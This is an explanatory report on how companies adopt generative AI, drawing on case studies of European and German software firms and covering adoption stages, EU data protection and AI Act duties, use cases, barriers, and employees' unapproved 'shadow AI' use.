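# How companies adopt generative AI: case-study findings on uses, barriers and governance

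## What adoption means and how case studies measure it

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or sound in response to a request. Most of it runs on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies began to adopt it widely after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. From 2023, researchers went into those companies to find out who used the software, for which tasks, what hindered its use and who set the rules.

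A company can buy licences for a generative AI tool in a day, but use often stays scattered, with a few enthusiasts in each department and a pilot (a limited trial before a wider decision) that nobody extends. *Resilient strategies for reducing decision-making uncertainty in generative AI and LLM integration*, a study of 16 organisations in seven countries that Rathnayake, Bandaranayake and colleagues presented in June 2025, describes many firms as stuck at isolated experiments. It points to old IT systems, the lack of a clear strategy, reluctant employees and worries about privacy and regulation. The gap between buying a tool and using it widely is puzzling partly because people use the word "adoption" for quite different things.

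### Three stages of adoption

Adoption is a company's move from first access to regular use of generative AI. Access means that the company has bought licences or opened accounts for its staff. Individual use means that employees use the tool for their own work when they choose to. Use built into a process means that the tool is a fixed part of how the company does a piece of work, and someone has decided at which step it is used, what goes into it and who checks the result.

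A hypothetical wholesaler of building materials buys an AI assistant in January for all 400 of its office staff, so access is 100%. By June, about 180 of them use it in a typical week, mostly to polish emails and shorten long documents, so individual use is 45%. The assistant has a fixed place in only one of the firm's 20 regular office processes, or 5%. In that process, the sales team uses it to draft quotations from a standard template, and a named colleague checks every price before a quotation goes out. The managing director could truthfully tell a journalist that the whole company has AI, even if the head of complaints has seen no change. A survey with only one question, on whether the firm "uses AI", would count it as an adopter.

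The wholesaler needed only one signature to get access to the tool, but using it in each process takes a separate decision. Somebody has to describe the steps, connect the tool to the right data, settle who is responsible for mistakes and persuade colleagues to give up the old way. An employee who has found a handy way to summarise contracts has done none of this, and if she leaves, the company will probably lose her method.

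The stages need not come in this order. In their literature review, *Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Companies*, Schneider, Abraham and Meske (2024) note that employees can reach tools such as ChatGPT whether or not their employer has introduced them. Individual use can therefore begin before the company provides access. Unapproved use, which researchers often call shadow IT or shadow AI, is employees' use of tools that the company has neither licensed nor allowed. Licence counts do not include it. The review, since revised, cites a 2025 survey in which more than 44% of 48,000 people reported using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies. That figure covers more than unapproved use, because an employee can also break a policy with an approved tool, for example by giving it confidential data.

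### How a multiple case study works

Licence counts and login figures measure the size of each stage in one company, but they do not explain the gaps between stages. To explain them, researchers can use a multiple case study, examining several organisations in depth by the same method and then comparing them. *Between Policy and Practice* (Neumann, Bischof and colleagues, 2026), a study of German software teams, followed the usual steps.

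Rathnayake and colleagues used "maximum variation sampling", deliberately choosing organisations of different types, industries and levels of experience with AI. Their sample included a carmaker's software site with about 450 employees, a software firm with about 150 and a consultancy with eight. When the same obstacle turns up in firms with little else in common, the peculiarities of one firm are unlikely to explain it. Such a sample is not meant to represent the economy as a whole.

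Neumann and colleagues then held 17 semi-structured interviews, in which researchers prepare questions but can follow up on unexpected answers. The interviews took place online between March and May 2025 and lasted roughly 30 to 45 minutes each, with one researcher asking questions and another taking notes. Interviewees might understand a word like "guideline" in different ways, so the researchers asked for concrete examples.

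Case-study findings depend a good deal on who is interviewed. Neumann and colleagues spoke to seven of the consultancy's eight employees, but to only four people at the carmaker's site. Rathnayake and colleagues held 18 interviews for 16 organisations, so nearly every organisation had a single interviewee. A head of strategy can describe licences and plans well enough, but may have to guess whether the accounts department uses the tool day to day.

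Documents offer a partial check. An internal guideline shows what management wanted, and researchers can ask employees whether they have read it. This works only where a written guideline exists, and only one of the three German companies had one specifically for generative AI.

Both teams used thematic analysis, which meant labelling passages in the transcripts and grouping the labels into recurring themes. Rathnayake and colleagues, for instance, had one label for high licence costs and rigid subscriptions and another for scarce resources and expertise. They grouped both under financial and infrastructure constraints, which they placed within a broad theme of technical and operational challenges. Labelling involves judgement, and two people may well label the same remark differently. In two of the three German cases, several researchers labelled part of the material independently and then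 discussed their differences with the lead author.

The last step is to compare the cases. Neumann and colleagues did this in a spreadsheet, with separate sheets for context such as licences and guidelines, for use cases (the specific tasks people use the tool for), and for benefits and barriers.

Researchers can use case studies to learn how and why something happens, including reasons that login figures don't show. For example, a developer might explain that she uses an unapproved chatbot because she finds it better than the approved one, and the security officer might explain why the company has approved only that one.

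Case studies cannot show how common a practice is. If two of three companies have unapproved use, we cannot infer that two thirds of German companies do, because the three were not chosen at random and would be too few even if they had been. Neumann and colleagues therefore claim "analytical rather than statistical generalization", meaning that their explanation may apply to other firms under similar conditions. They caution that all three of their companies work under similar German regulatory conditions, so the explanation may not apply in other countries. It can also become outdated, because the answers date from spring 2025 and the tools have changed greatly since.

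### Technology, organisation, environment

Neumann and colleagues sort what they heard using the TOE framework, which groups influences on adoption into technology, organisation and environment.

Technology covers the tool itself and the systems it has to work with, such as an old stock database that the AI assistant cannot read. Organisation covers the company's own people, money and rules. For example, the management team may not understand what generative AI can do. Environment covers outside pressure, such as a data protection law that limits which customer details the company may send to a supplier. At the invented wholesaler, all three could hold up the complaints process at once, because the assistant cannot read past orders, no manager has asked for a better process, and every complaint contains a customer's name and address.

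The framework groups influences on adoption but does not rank them, and some influences belong in more than one category. Privacy concerns, for example, depend on where the tool sends data, what company policy allows and what the law requires. Neumann and colleagues use this overlap to explain the barriers they found, which they trace to a poor fit between the categories. In their account, companies turn legal pressure into policy without considering which tools employees use or what the organisation can manage, and policy and practice then diverge.

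### Data protection law: what employees may type in

Practitioners ask whether they may use generative AI tools at all and whether they can safely give them sensitive data, according to earlier research by Bahi and colleagues, quoted by Neumann and colleagues. In the European Union, the answers depend largely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act.

The GDPR governs personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, such as a customer's address or a colleague's appraisal. It allows companies to put personal data into an outside tool under certain conditions. According to *GDPR questions and answers*, guidance from the consultancy ODO 24, an organisation that uses ChatGPT under business terms is responsible for both what its staff enter and what the tool produces. OpenAI then acts as a processor, a firm that handles data on the organisation's behalf,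 and the two need a data processing agreement to govern the transfer. The organisation also needs a legal ground for processing the data.

An employee's private account is not covered by any such agreement between employer and supplier, so unapproved use is a legal problem as well as a managerial one. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, disclosed in *Caution* (2024) that it had received several reports of data breaches after employees shared personal data about patients or customers with a chatbot. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, an employee at a telecom company had entered a file that included customer addresses. Even a single entry like this may be a breach, because it gives the chatbot's supplier access to data it has no authority to see. "Several reports" does not show how often this happens.

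The Hamburg data protection authority (2023) warned that suppliers may train their models on what users enter, so that personal data and business secrets could reach other companies. It advised organisations to put in writing which tools staff may use and under what conditions, with examples of permitted and prohibited uses. The GDPR covers only the personal data, whereas a rule against pasting in product plans protects the company's own secrets, even if employees call both rules "data protection". People also have a right to have their data corrected or erased, and German data protection authorities want companies to have working procedures for both. heise online, in *Data protection conference sets GDPR guidelines for AI applications*, objects that nobody can delete information from a language model; at most, a company can stop the application from repeating it.

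These rules may change. On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed a negotiating position on simplifying the GDPR and related laws, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported a day later, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. This position is not law, so companies still have to follow the current GDPR.

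### The AI Act: duties for companies that use AI

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It distinguishes between providers and deployers. Providers develop AI systems, or have them developed, and supply them under their own name. A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for private use, according to the definition quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Most companies that buy an AI assistant are deployers, but a company can take on a provider's heavier duties, for example if it changes the purpose of a general tool in a way that makes it high-risk.

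The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists four levels of risk, which determine the duties that apply. Unacceptable uses, such as emotion recognition in workplaces, are illegal. High-risk uses include software that sorts job applicants' CVs. For limited-risk uses, the main duty is to be open about the use of AI, and the fourth level covers uses with minimal or no risk. The level depends on the system's purpose, so an assistant that shortens meeting notes and a system that ranks applicants can fall under different rules even if they run on the same language model.

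In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. With the dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the position for deployers in December 2026 is this:

| What a company that uses AI must do | Applies from |
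|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited practices, such as emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Avoid the newly prohibited sexual deepfakes made without consent, and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Support the AI literacy of its staff | 2 February 2025; in a softer form since 27 July 2026 |
| Tell people about deepfakes and certain other uses | 2 August 2026 |
| Meet the duties for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
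| Meet the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The duty on AI literacy affects ordinary offices more than any other. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since the amendment, they have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but do not have to guarantee any particular level. The European Parliament and Council justified the change by citing the burden on companies, especially smaller ones. A company that offers no training or guidance would still struggle to show that it complies.

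The duty of openness matters most to publishers. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, deployers must tell people when they are seeing a deepfake or reading AI-generated text on a matter of public interest that the publisher released without human review or editorial control. Human review means that a person checks AI output before it is used or published. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *AI Transparency*, stresses that the review must be genuine and that someone must hold editorial responsibility. A newsroom whose editors check and take responsibility for every article does not need to label the text.

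Deployers have much more to do when a system is high-risk. Their duties, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, include following the provider's instructions, assigning oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, monitoring the system and keeping its logs for at least six months. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace.

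Lawmakers postponed all this largely because the European standards bodies and national authorities were behind schedule. The standards bodies were supposed to deliver technical standards, which providers can follow to show that they comply, by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one, and had published one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

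The AI Act's high-risk rules rarely apply to everyday office tasks such as drafting, summarising and coding, but the GDPR applies as soon as someone enters a customer's name. The dates also affect how to interpret the interviews, because an employee who called the AI Act a barrier in spring 2025 was expecting the rules for uses such as recruitment to apply in August 2026, 16 months earlier than they now will.

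## Seven European software organisations

Software companies had an early reason to try generative AI because language models can write code. Much of the first research on its use in software work looked at individual programmers. In *Still just personal assistants?*, Kemell, Saarikallio and colleagues (2025) instead studied how seven European companies adopted the tools and what difference the tools made. They concluded that people still used generative AI mainly as a personal assistant for their own individual work.

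### Fifteen interviews and one long observation

Kemell and colleagues held 15 semi-structured interviews, about two per company, and observed one of the companies over a longer period. They analysed 28 transcripts. If each interview produced one transcript, the other 13 presumably come from the observed company, which would then account for about half of the transcripts. Practices specific to that company could therefore seem more common among the seven than they were.

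The team marked 456 quotations and labelled them with 66 different codes, which it sorted into six themes. It applied codes 557 times in total, so some quotations carry more than one. Each code occurs about eight times on average, but eight occurrences may come from eight people who share a worry or from one person who kept returning to it, so the totals are a poor guide to how widespread anything was.

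Kemell (2025) published the full list of codes, *Thematic Analysis Results (Research Paper Appendix)*, on 6 May 2025. The article did not appear until October, but the researchers must have finished their interviews before the codes were published, so its findings describe practice that was at least 19 months old by December 2026.

*Adopt-an-AI-Researcher* (Sami, Rasheed and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Kemell also co-wrote, describes all seven companies as software organisations. The results concern software development, so they don't show how journalists, production planners or chemists use the same tools. The seven companies also adopted generative AI in different ways. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) interprets the study as evidence that companies differ in their experience, aims, restrictions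 and willingness to take risks. It presents these differences as a reason to distrust "maturity models" in which every company goes through the same stages, from first experiments to agents that carry out several steps with little human input.

### Tasks and benefits

The companies were using generative AI for 25 types of task. This count doesn't measure how often they used it, so it doesn't show how deep adoption was. A type of task could be on the list because a whole department uses AI for it every day or because one developer tries it now and then.

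In the months that followed, between May and November 2025, Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 software professionals in 38 countries for *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*. Of the 162 who named tasks, about 71% used the tools to write or complete code. About 24% used them for checking, such as reviewing code or generating test cases, and 22% for maintenance, such as finding bugs or working out what old code does. About 23% used them to look things up, learn, brainstorm or solve problems. Smaller groups used them to draft requirements (15%) or plan projects (6%). The 25 types may well divide the work differently from the survey's categories.

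The respondents named about two tasks each. If employees at the seven companies were similar to these respondents, a company could have a long list of uses even though most of its employees used generative AI for only one or two tasks.

Giray and colleagues call one of their groups "personal assistance", which covers activities such as brainstorming and looking up information. Kemell and colleagues use the term more broadly to describe how people use the tools, so it also includes a developer asking a chatbot to write code for her own assignment.

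Kemell and colleagues identified 12 benefits, though they say only that generative AI "can potentially" produce benefits of various kinds. In the survey by Giray and colleagues, the main benefits reported were shorter completion times, better support for knowledge work, higher quality and higher productivity. Giray and colleagues treat these as opinions because most of the respondents' organisations had no objective measures. Similar caution applies to the 12 benefits, because the companies had trouble measuring what the tools achieved.

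### What held the companies back

The study lists ten challenges, which Neumann and colleagues divide into six for organisations and four for individual users. In their abstract, Kemell and colleagues highlight four of the organisational challenges: data privacy and legislation, a fast-moving market of tools, the difficulty of measuring a positive effect, and possible resistance to change. Neumann and colleagues also mention old IT systems and the "black box" problem, that nobody can see how a language model arrives at its answer.

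**Data privacy and legislation.** Many AI services run on the supplier's servers, so developers who want help with code have to send it outside the company. According to *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026), this creates immediate tension with European rules when the service may process company code or sensitive data. Clients also often influence which tools developers may use. Alami and colleagues studied a Danish software company with 1,200 employees, which they call SoftHouse, that makes systems for public health, government administration and taxation. Some of its clients prohibit commercial cloud tools altogether, so the tools a developer may use depend on the project.

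A company can keep its data private by running a model on its own machines. One lead engineer at SoftHouse tried this, but the experiment failed for lack of computing power. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), based on interviews with 16 practitioners from 12 companies, reports that confidentiality often forced companies to use smaller local models, which interviewees found less capable than the large ones in the cloud. A model that meets a company's privacy requirements can therefore be too weak to be worth using.

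Before staff can use a new tool, somebody has to check its security, agree a contract and explain the rules. The market is moving fast, and a company may have to repeat much of this work when it changes supplier. SoftHouse began its AI programme in January 2025 with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Three months later, after engineers complained about the quality of the code, it replaced Copilot with Claude Code and Claude Desktop.

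Staying with one supplier does not guarantee stability either. An engineer quoted in *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (2026) complained that suppliers "can change the model or access terms anytime". One company in the study by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues needed to be able to reproduce earlier results, so it had to consider whether a supplier would keep old model versions available. Managers may reasonably prefer to wait until the market settles, but their employees can open private accounts in the meantime.

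The time a developer saves with generative AI can overstate the company's gain. Suppose she writes a function in one hour instead of two, but a colleague needs 40 minutes longer to review it because the code is unfamiliar to both of them. She can truthfully report saving an hour, although the company has gained only 20 minutes. Even that gain may not be visible if the release date depends on the client. The manager who has to renew the licences has only anecdotes about their benefits to weigh against their exact cost.

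SoftHouse wanted half of its software engineers to adopt AI, but after a year it had missed that target. Counting users is much easier than measuring benefits, but reaching the target would not have shown whether the company's software had become better or cheaper.

**Resistance to change.** Kemell and colleagues call resistance to change a "potential" challenge, and the Danish case seems to support their caution. Alami and colleagues interviewed 21 people at SoftHouse in 2026 and found little opposition to AI itself. They attributed limited use mainly to compliance rules, tools that suited some roles better than others, and the difficulty of experimenting alongside normal work. However, the interviewees had volunteered through the director of the AI programme, so determined opponents may have stayed away.

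Accepting the tools did not remove the difficulties of using them. Interviewees worried about answering for code they had not written, and some found their work less satisfying or were tired by the constant checking. Some kept quiet about their use because they feared their colleagues' judgement. One engineer, whose experiments fell into a grey area of the rules, was "very hesitant" to share them. Managers may find it hard to tell such silence from refusal, but the remedy is different, because promoting AI does not help an engineer who needs to know whether the client's contract allows it.

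### Writing prompts

Individuals struggled most with writing prompts, the requests that a user types into the tool. Kemell and colleagues report that people were unsure what makes a prompt good in general and did not know how to write one for their particular task.

General advice helps more with the first problem than with the second. A developer might ask for "a test for the invoice function" and get a tidy test for an ordinary invoice. She also needed the test to cover refunds and foreign currencies and to follow her team's conventions, but she knows these requirements so well that she did not think to write them down. She will have to supply different facts for the next task.

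Giray and colleagues' respondents still counted prompting among the main challenges in 2025. The recurring barriers that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues describe in 2026 have less to do with how prompts are worded. They include scattered documentation, more material than the model can process at once, and company-specific languages and definitions that are barely covered in the models' training. One interviewee thought it unfair to compare agents with developers, "since the agents do not have all the information", a problem that training in prompt writing cannot fix. Two interviewees said that for complex or niche tasks it was "faster to write code from scratch" than to check and repair the tool's output.

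Skill with prompts is also hard to pass on. SoftHouse encouraged its projects to experiment and share what they learned. It set up a central knowledge hub and appointed an "AI ambassador" in each project, although not all of them had experience with AI. Sharing worked where experienced users helped their teammates, but less well between occupations. One test engineer found that many of the shared examples had little to do with her job.

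### Still personal assistants?

Using generative AI as a personal assistant belongs to the stage of individual use. Two findings from Kemell and colleagues are consistent with this. Good practices and use cases were "still emerging", and a company can hardly build a tool into a process before it has settled how to use it. Prompting was also prominent among the challenges, and when employees each have to work out how to prompt on their own, their methods are likely to remain individual.

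How the tools arrived helps explain the result. In many organisations, the push to adopt them came from developers who tried chatbots on repetitive tasks, according to *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* (2025). People who start this way solve their own work problems first. Neumann and colleagues reached the same conclusion about personal use in the German companies they studied in spring 2025.

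The researchers interviewed only a few people at each company and observed only one company at length, so they may have missed uses of generative AI that were built into a company's processes. They conclude that the tools served "primarily" as personal assistants, which allows for exceptions.

The date of the interviews is a more serious limitation, because the tools can now do much more of a task without help. The change shows in the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026).

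At SoftHouse, Alami and colleagues recorded how far each interviewee had gone. In assisted use, the employee still writes most of the result. In delegated use, the tool takes on substantial tasks and the employee reviews its plans and checks its work. In agentic use, the tool runs through several steps automatically and stops at fixed points for a person's approval. Counting their interviewees by occupation gives this distribution:

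| Level of use at SoftHouse, 2026 | Software engineers | Architects and testers | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Delegated | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Agentic | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Other, including use restricted by clients | 2 | 0 | 0 |

All five managers were at the assisted level, where they mostly had documents drafted for them. Half of the ten engineers had moved beyond it, and the term "personal assistant", meaning a tool that suggests while a person does most of the writing, no longer describes how they use AI. The sample was small and the participants volunteered, so the shares would probably be different across the whole company.

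An engineer who hands a whole task to an agent may still be using it as a personal tool. The agent is far more capable than the assistant she had in early 2025, but her company has not necessarily built it into a process. SoftHouse encouraged the use of AI without requiring it, and a year after the launch it was still preparing a comprehensive internal policy.

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues come closer to testing whether companies had taken that further step. They classified 12 companies by the most advanced practice each had built into its regular work. For seven, this was an assistant provided by the employer. Four had given agents specific tasks, such as reviewing code, writing documentation or analysing error logs, and one used several agents that passed work between them. The researchers recruited through professional networks, which favoured people who already knew about AI, and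 a company's most advanced practice is ahead of its usual practice. Even so, more than half of the companies had not got beyond assistants. These are different companies from Kemell's seven, so the figures do not show how those seven have developed since.

The four companies that had given agents specific tasks chose work whose results people could check, and they kept human review or other safeguards before passing the output on. One company reported that its code-review agents had cut the time to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours. Another, which works under safety regulations, had built an experimental chain of agents to assess the risks of malfunctions. The chain produced a table of requirements, which a person evaluated at the end. The company did not put the chain into regular use because the regulations require it to document the limits of a tool's behaviour, and it could not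 do that for a system that may answer the same question differently each time.

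## Three German organisations: written policy and actual use

The three German organisations that Neumann and colleagues studied ranged from one with a detailed guideline to one with almost no rules. In interviews in spring 2025, the researchers asked employees which tools they actually used. The interviews covered chatbots and coding assistants rather than agents.

The researchers gave the organisations pseudonyms. Dinoco is one of the world's largest carmakers, and the study covers a German software site where about 450 people develop products such as cockpit software. Gray Matter Technologies (GMT) has about 150 employees in Germany and Austria and builds web shops and business software for outside clients. Insight Inc. is a consultancy of eight people, all working remotely, who join client teams for six months to two years. The interviewees' clients were in banking.

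All three organisations use agile methods, developing software in short cycles with frequent feedback. Of the 17 interviewees, six were developers, three were product owners and eight were coaches. A product owner decides what the team should build next, and a coach helps the team organise its work. Seven of the eight coaches work at Insight Inc., so it is hard to tell whether their habits come from the consultancy's loose rules or from the job. Nobody from a compliance or legal department took part, so the information about the rules comes from internal documents and from the people who had to follow them.

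### Who chooses the tools

At Dinoco, the compliance department and top management decide on licences. They avoid risk and prefer established suppliers, and the carmaker got Copilot through its existing Office 365 contracts. One developer said Dinoco had an agreement that nobody may use its data to evaluate or train the Copilot model.

GMT has a more elaborate procedure. Its guideline sorts tools by the AI Act's risk levels, and the company keeps a whitelist of tools that staff may use. Anyone who wants a different tool needs management's approval, and an internal group of experts examines the tool. The main criteria are customer data protection, legal compliance, the risk of leaks and control over tools that send usage data outside the company.

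The AI Act's levels are an awkward basis for a list of tools, because they depend on what a system is for. Most of GMT's other criteria concern data, and a tool with a harmless purpose can still send a client's code to a supplier.

Insight Inc. has no comparable structure. According to one coach, people without formal guidelines often rely on "personal judgement, experience or informal principles". This leaves them free to experiment, but another coach said it led to uncertainty and very individual practices. Interviewees wanted clear, practical and legally sound guidance, which the researchers consider especially important for less experienced users.

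In spring 2025 the organisations had licensed the following tools:

| Tool | Dinoco | GMT | Insight Inc. |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT Pro | No | No | Yes |
| GitHub Copilot | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes | Yes | No |

None of them had licensed the writing aid DeepL Write or Google's Gemini and NotebookLM.

Unlike most German companies, Dinoco and GMT had both generative AI tools and rules for using them. In summer 2025, the digital industry association Bitkom commissioned a survey of 604 companies with at least 20 employees. According to Bitkom's *Beschäftigte nutzen vermehrt Schatten-KI* (2025), 26% gave their staff access to generative AI, and the share was 43% among companies with 500 or more employees. Of all the companies surveyed, 23% had rules for using it, up from 15% a year earlier.

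### ChatGPT in "private time"

ChatGPT was the most frequently used tool in all three organisations, including the two that had not licensed it. Dinoco had an informal understanding that developers used it in their "private time". Several interviewees there used the Pro version for work, though the company had no licences for it. Coaches and product owners used ChatGPT often, and developers used it less often.

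Calling it private time does little to reduce the risk. If a developer pastes a faulty function from the cockpit software into her own ChatGPT account in the evening, the code still belongs to Dinoco and goes to a supplier outside Dinoco's negotiated contracts. The phrase probably helps more with relations at work, because it spares the developer from feeling that she is breaking a rule and her manager from having to enforce it.

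It is unclear whether Dinoco had such a rule. Neumann and colleagues write that the use of ChatGPT was "not explicitly regulated" there, but they also describe the tool as unapproved and its use as shadow IT. Both descriptions can be correct if the company only decided which tools to allow, without explicitly banning the rest. An employee may then assume that ChatGPT is permitted because no rule forbids it, while a compliance officer may consider it banned because it was never approved.

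GMT is a clearer case because it had a whitelist and had not approved ChatGPT. The researchers report, based on interviews and a survey, that ChatGPT was still the most used tool. They do not describe the survey in their methods, so we cannot tell how many people answered or how often they used ChatGPT. The finding is still plausible. In *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry*, 90% of the 109 software professionals who answered a survey between April and August 2025 used ChatGPT, and 55% used GitHub Copilot. These figures include both approved and unapproved use.

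Insight Inc. paid for ChatGPT, but some employees switched to private accounts for sensitive topics because they wanted to keep the data separate. If a topic involves a client's personal data, using a private account puts the data that most needs protection outside the company's agreement with the supplier.

### Two approvals by email

GMT's policies treat AI output as a recommendation that a person has to review. Under its guideline, employees may use AI-generated content only after two independent, authorised people have checked it and approved it by email.

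If a team got 30 snippets of code a day from its assistant and two reviewers each spent five minutes on every snippet, the reviews would take five hours of staff time a day. Each snippet would have to save the developer more than ten minutes for the team to gain anything, and many snippets are a few standard lines that she could type in two minutes. She would also have to wait for both reviewers' emails before carrying on. If the assistant completed lines as she typed, she might accept far more than 30 suggestions a day.

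Neumann and colleagues call the rule unworkable because it would create constant bottlenecks. They do not report how many approvals GMT's staff sent or how often people ignored the rule, so its effect in practice is unknown.

The rule addresses a real problem. Interviewees worried about hidden dependencies, where a change in one part of a program can break another part in ways the snippet does not reveal. A developer needs to understand the code thoroughly to notice this, and a second reader may catch what she missed. But the guideline prescribes the same procedure for a trivial comment as for a function that handles payments. If the invented team sent only its three riskiest snippets to two reviewers, the checks would take 30 minutes a day.

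GMT employees who wanted to try a model the company had not yet evaluated had to request an assessment or find an approved alternative. At both GMT and Dinoco, employees managed their own accounts and had to find out for themselves whether the company had approved a model. Some feared having to justify their use of AI to a supervisor, especially if an experiment produced nothing.

### Who used generative AI for what

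The researchers found 21 use cases: eight in coding, seven in documentation and six in creative work. Each occurred in at least two of the three organisations. This count, like Kemell's count of 25 types of task in seven companies, measures the variety of uses and not how often people used the tools.

Product owners used generative AI to brainstorm, test their ideas and write requirements faster. One product owner at GMT who was unsure of professional phrasing used Microsoft Copilot every day for emails to customers, particularly in English. Coaches used generative AI to improve the wording of team surveys, help with the first draft of a presentation and think of new formats for retrospectives, the meetings in which a team discusses how it works.

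Developers mostly used generative AI for routine work, such as boilerplate code and repetitive tests. They also asked it to explain old code and give a second opinion on their own. One developer at GMT now writes more documentation because it takes less time. For many technical questions, ChatGPT had replaced web searches as the "first point of contact".

None of the interviewees used generative AI to make decisions or run meetings. They mentioned concerns about quality and ethics, and doubted that their teams would accept it.

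Product owners found the tools valuable, while developers were more reserved. At Dinoco, developers described the productivity gains as "modest or even neutral", and one senior developer said productivity "cannot meaningfully be measured". Senior developers who worked with old systems reported very little gain.

The tasks explain much of this difference. A product owner can read a draft email and see within a minute whether it says what she means. A developer who wants to change an old system has to explain to the assistant how the system's parts are connected, then test the answer. Dinoco's developers said that supplying enough context took a long time and that incomplete prompts often produced generic or unusable answers. More than half of the respondents in *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* likewise rated the tools' inability to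 grasp a whole project as very or extremely challenging.

Experience may also matter. In the same survey, 78% of engineers with less than five years' experience found giving very specific instructions effective, compared with 39% of those with more than 15 years. This finding is about one way of writing prompts, not productivity, but it is consistent with the more sceptical tone of the senior developers at Dinoco. The contrast with product owners is less certain, because only three took part and they relied less on the tools the developers used.

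### Training on the guideline

None of the three organisations offered practical training or coaching in generative AI to its software teams. GMT's policy provided for at least two training sessions a year on AI applications and the law. Some interviewees had never heard of them, and others said the sessions only explained the guideline.

A session about the guideline might help a company show that it had acted on its AI literacy duty under the AI Act, but it does not teach a product owner how much background to put into a prompt, or a developer how to spot a function the AI has made up.

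GMT's experience is also a reason to read surveys on training with caution. According to IAB (2026), a report from Germany's Institute for Employment Research, about half of the establishments that use generative AI offer or plan to offer training, and GMT could truthfully have counted itself among them. But IU Internationale Hochschule's *IU-Studie* (2026) surveyed 2,000 employees in Germany in spring 2026, and almost one in three felt left alone by their manager when it came to AI.

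### How strict rules can lead to unapproved use

Neumann and colleagues argue that rules meant to prevent risk can lead to unapproved use if they ignore how teams work. For example, a developer facing a deadline could open a chatbot in her browser within seconds instead of waiting for the expert group to assess a tool. She would then have good reason not to mention it.

The company then cannot see which data she has entered or tell colleagues to check her code with particular care. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of risks to critical infrastructure, likewise describes how personal accounts and consumer tools reduce what an organisation can see and audit. Neumann and colleagues conclude that a ban without practical alternatives merely moves use into informal arrangements, which may increase the risk.

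Dinoco and GMT are not simple examples of this, because both had licensed GitHub Copilot and Microsoft Copilot. The researchers reply that a licensed tool is of little help if data protection rules prevent people from using it with realistic material. At GMT, for instance, employees could not use AI on code containing encryption keys or personal data. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument harder to test. If we call every tool that employees like less than ChatGPT "impractical", no company could count as evidence against the claim. A better test would measure unapproved use in one company before and after it introduced a tool that staff could use for their real work. The researchers interviewed people only once, so they could not make this comparison.

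There is clearer evidence of secret use at companies that ban generative AI outright. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, included eight people whose companies prohibited generative AI. Five of them admitted to using it anyway. One participant, who sometimes has other employees reporting to them, had knowingly overlooked such use. The group is very small, and these professionals have an unusually strong reason to ignore a ban because the tools can make inaccessible software easier to use.

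Secret use also does not prove that a ban has made things worse. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 employees use a public chatbot openly, and 25 continue in secret after the company bans it. Secret use has risen, but the total number of users has fallen by more than half. Whether the company is safer depends on what those 25 people type in and whether they would have been more careful in the open. The German interviews give no figures for either.

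There is also evidence that unapproved use has other causes. In *Schatten-KI*, a report for the German Economic Institute, Engels and Hammermann (2026) find that just under three in ten employees who use AI at work use tools their employer has not provided. This is most common where employers promote AI skills, which is not what we would expect if strict and unhelpful employers were the main cause. Engels and Hammermann think it reflects demand from people who have learned what AI can do and want to apply it. Their finding is compatible with the argument, since an employer can encourage people to learn about AI and still give them a poor tool. Some of these employers may also tolerate tools they have not provided. Training staff without giving them good tools could well increase the use of private accounts.

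Employers are poorly placed to judge the scale of the problem. In the Bitkom survey, 8% of companies said that private use of AI tools at work was widespread, and 17% knew of isolated cases. Another 17% assumed it happened but were not sure. The IAB researchers regard the results of their company survey as closer to a lower limit for generative AI use at work, because employees can use it without the company's knowledge.

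### The case for strict rules

The compliance department has good reasons to worry. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. A company can't be sure who will see its code once it is on someone else's servers.

The benefits and the risks also fall on different people. A developer at GMT might save half an hour by pasting a client's code into ChatGPT, but if the code leaks, GMT could lose the client. The compliance officer gains nothing from the time saved and may have to answer for the leak, so she will prefer stricter rules than the developer, even if both are sensible.

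*Detecting Shadow AI* also cites IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, in which one organisation in five had suffered a breach because of unapproved AI. Organisations with a lot of unapproved use paid an average of $670,000 more per breach. They may have had weaker security overall, so unapproved AI may not explain the whole difference. The figures still justify concern about uncontrolled tools, and they also show why a company should not push its employees towards them.

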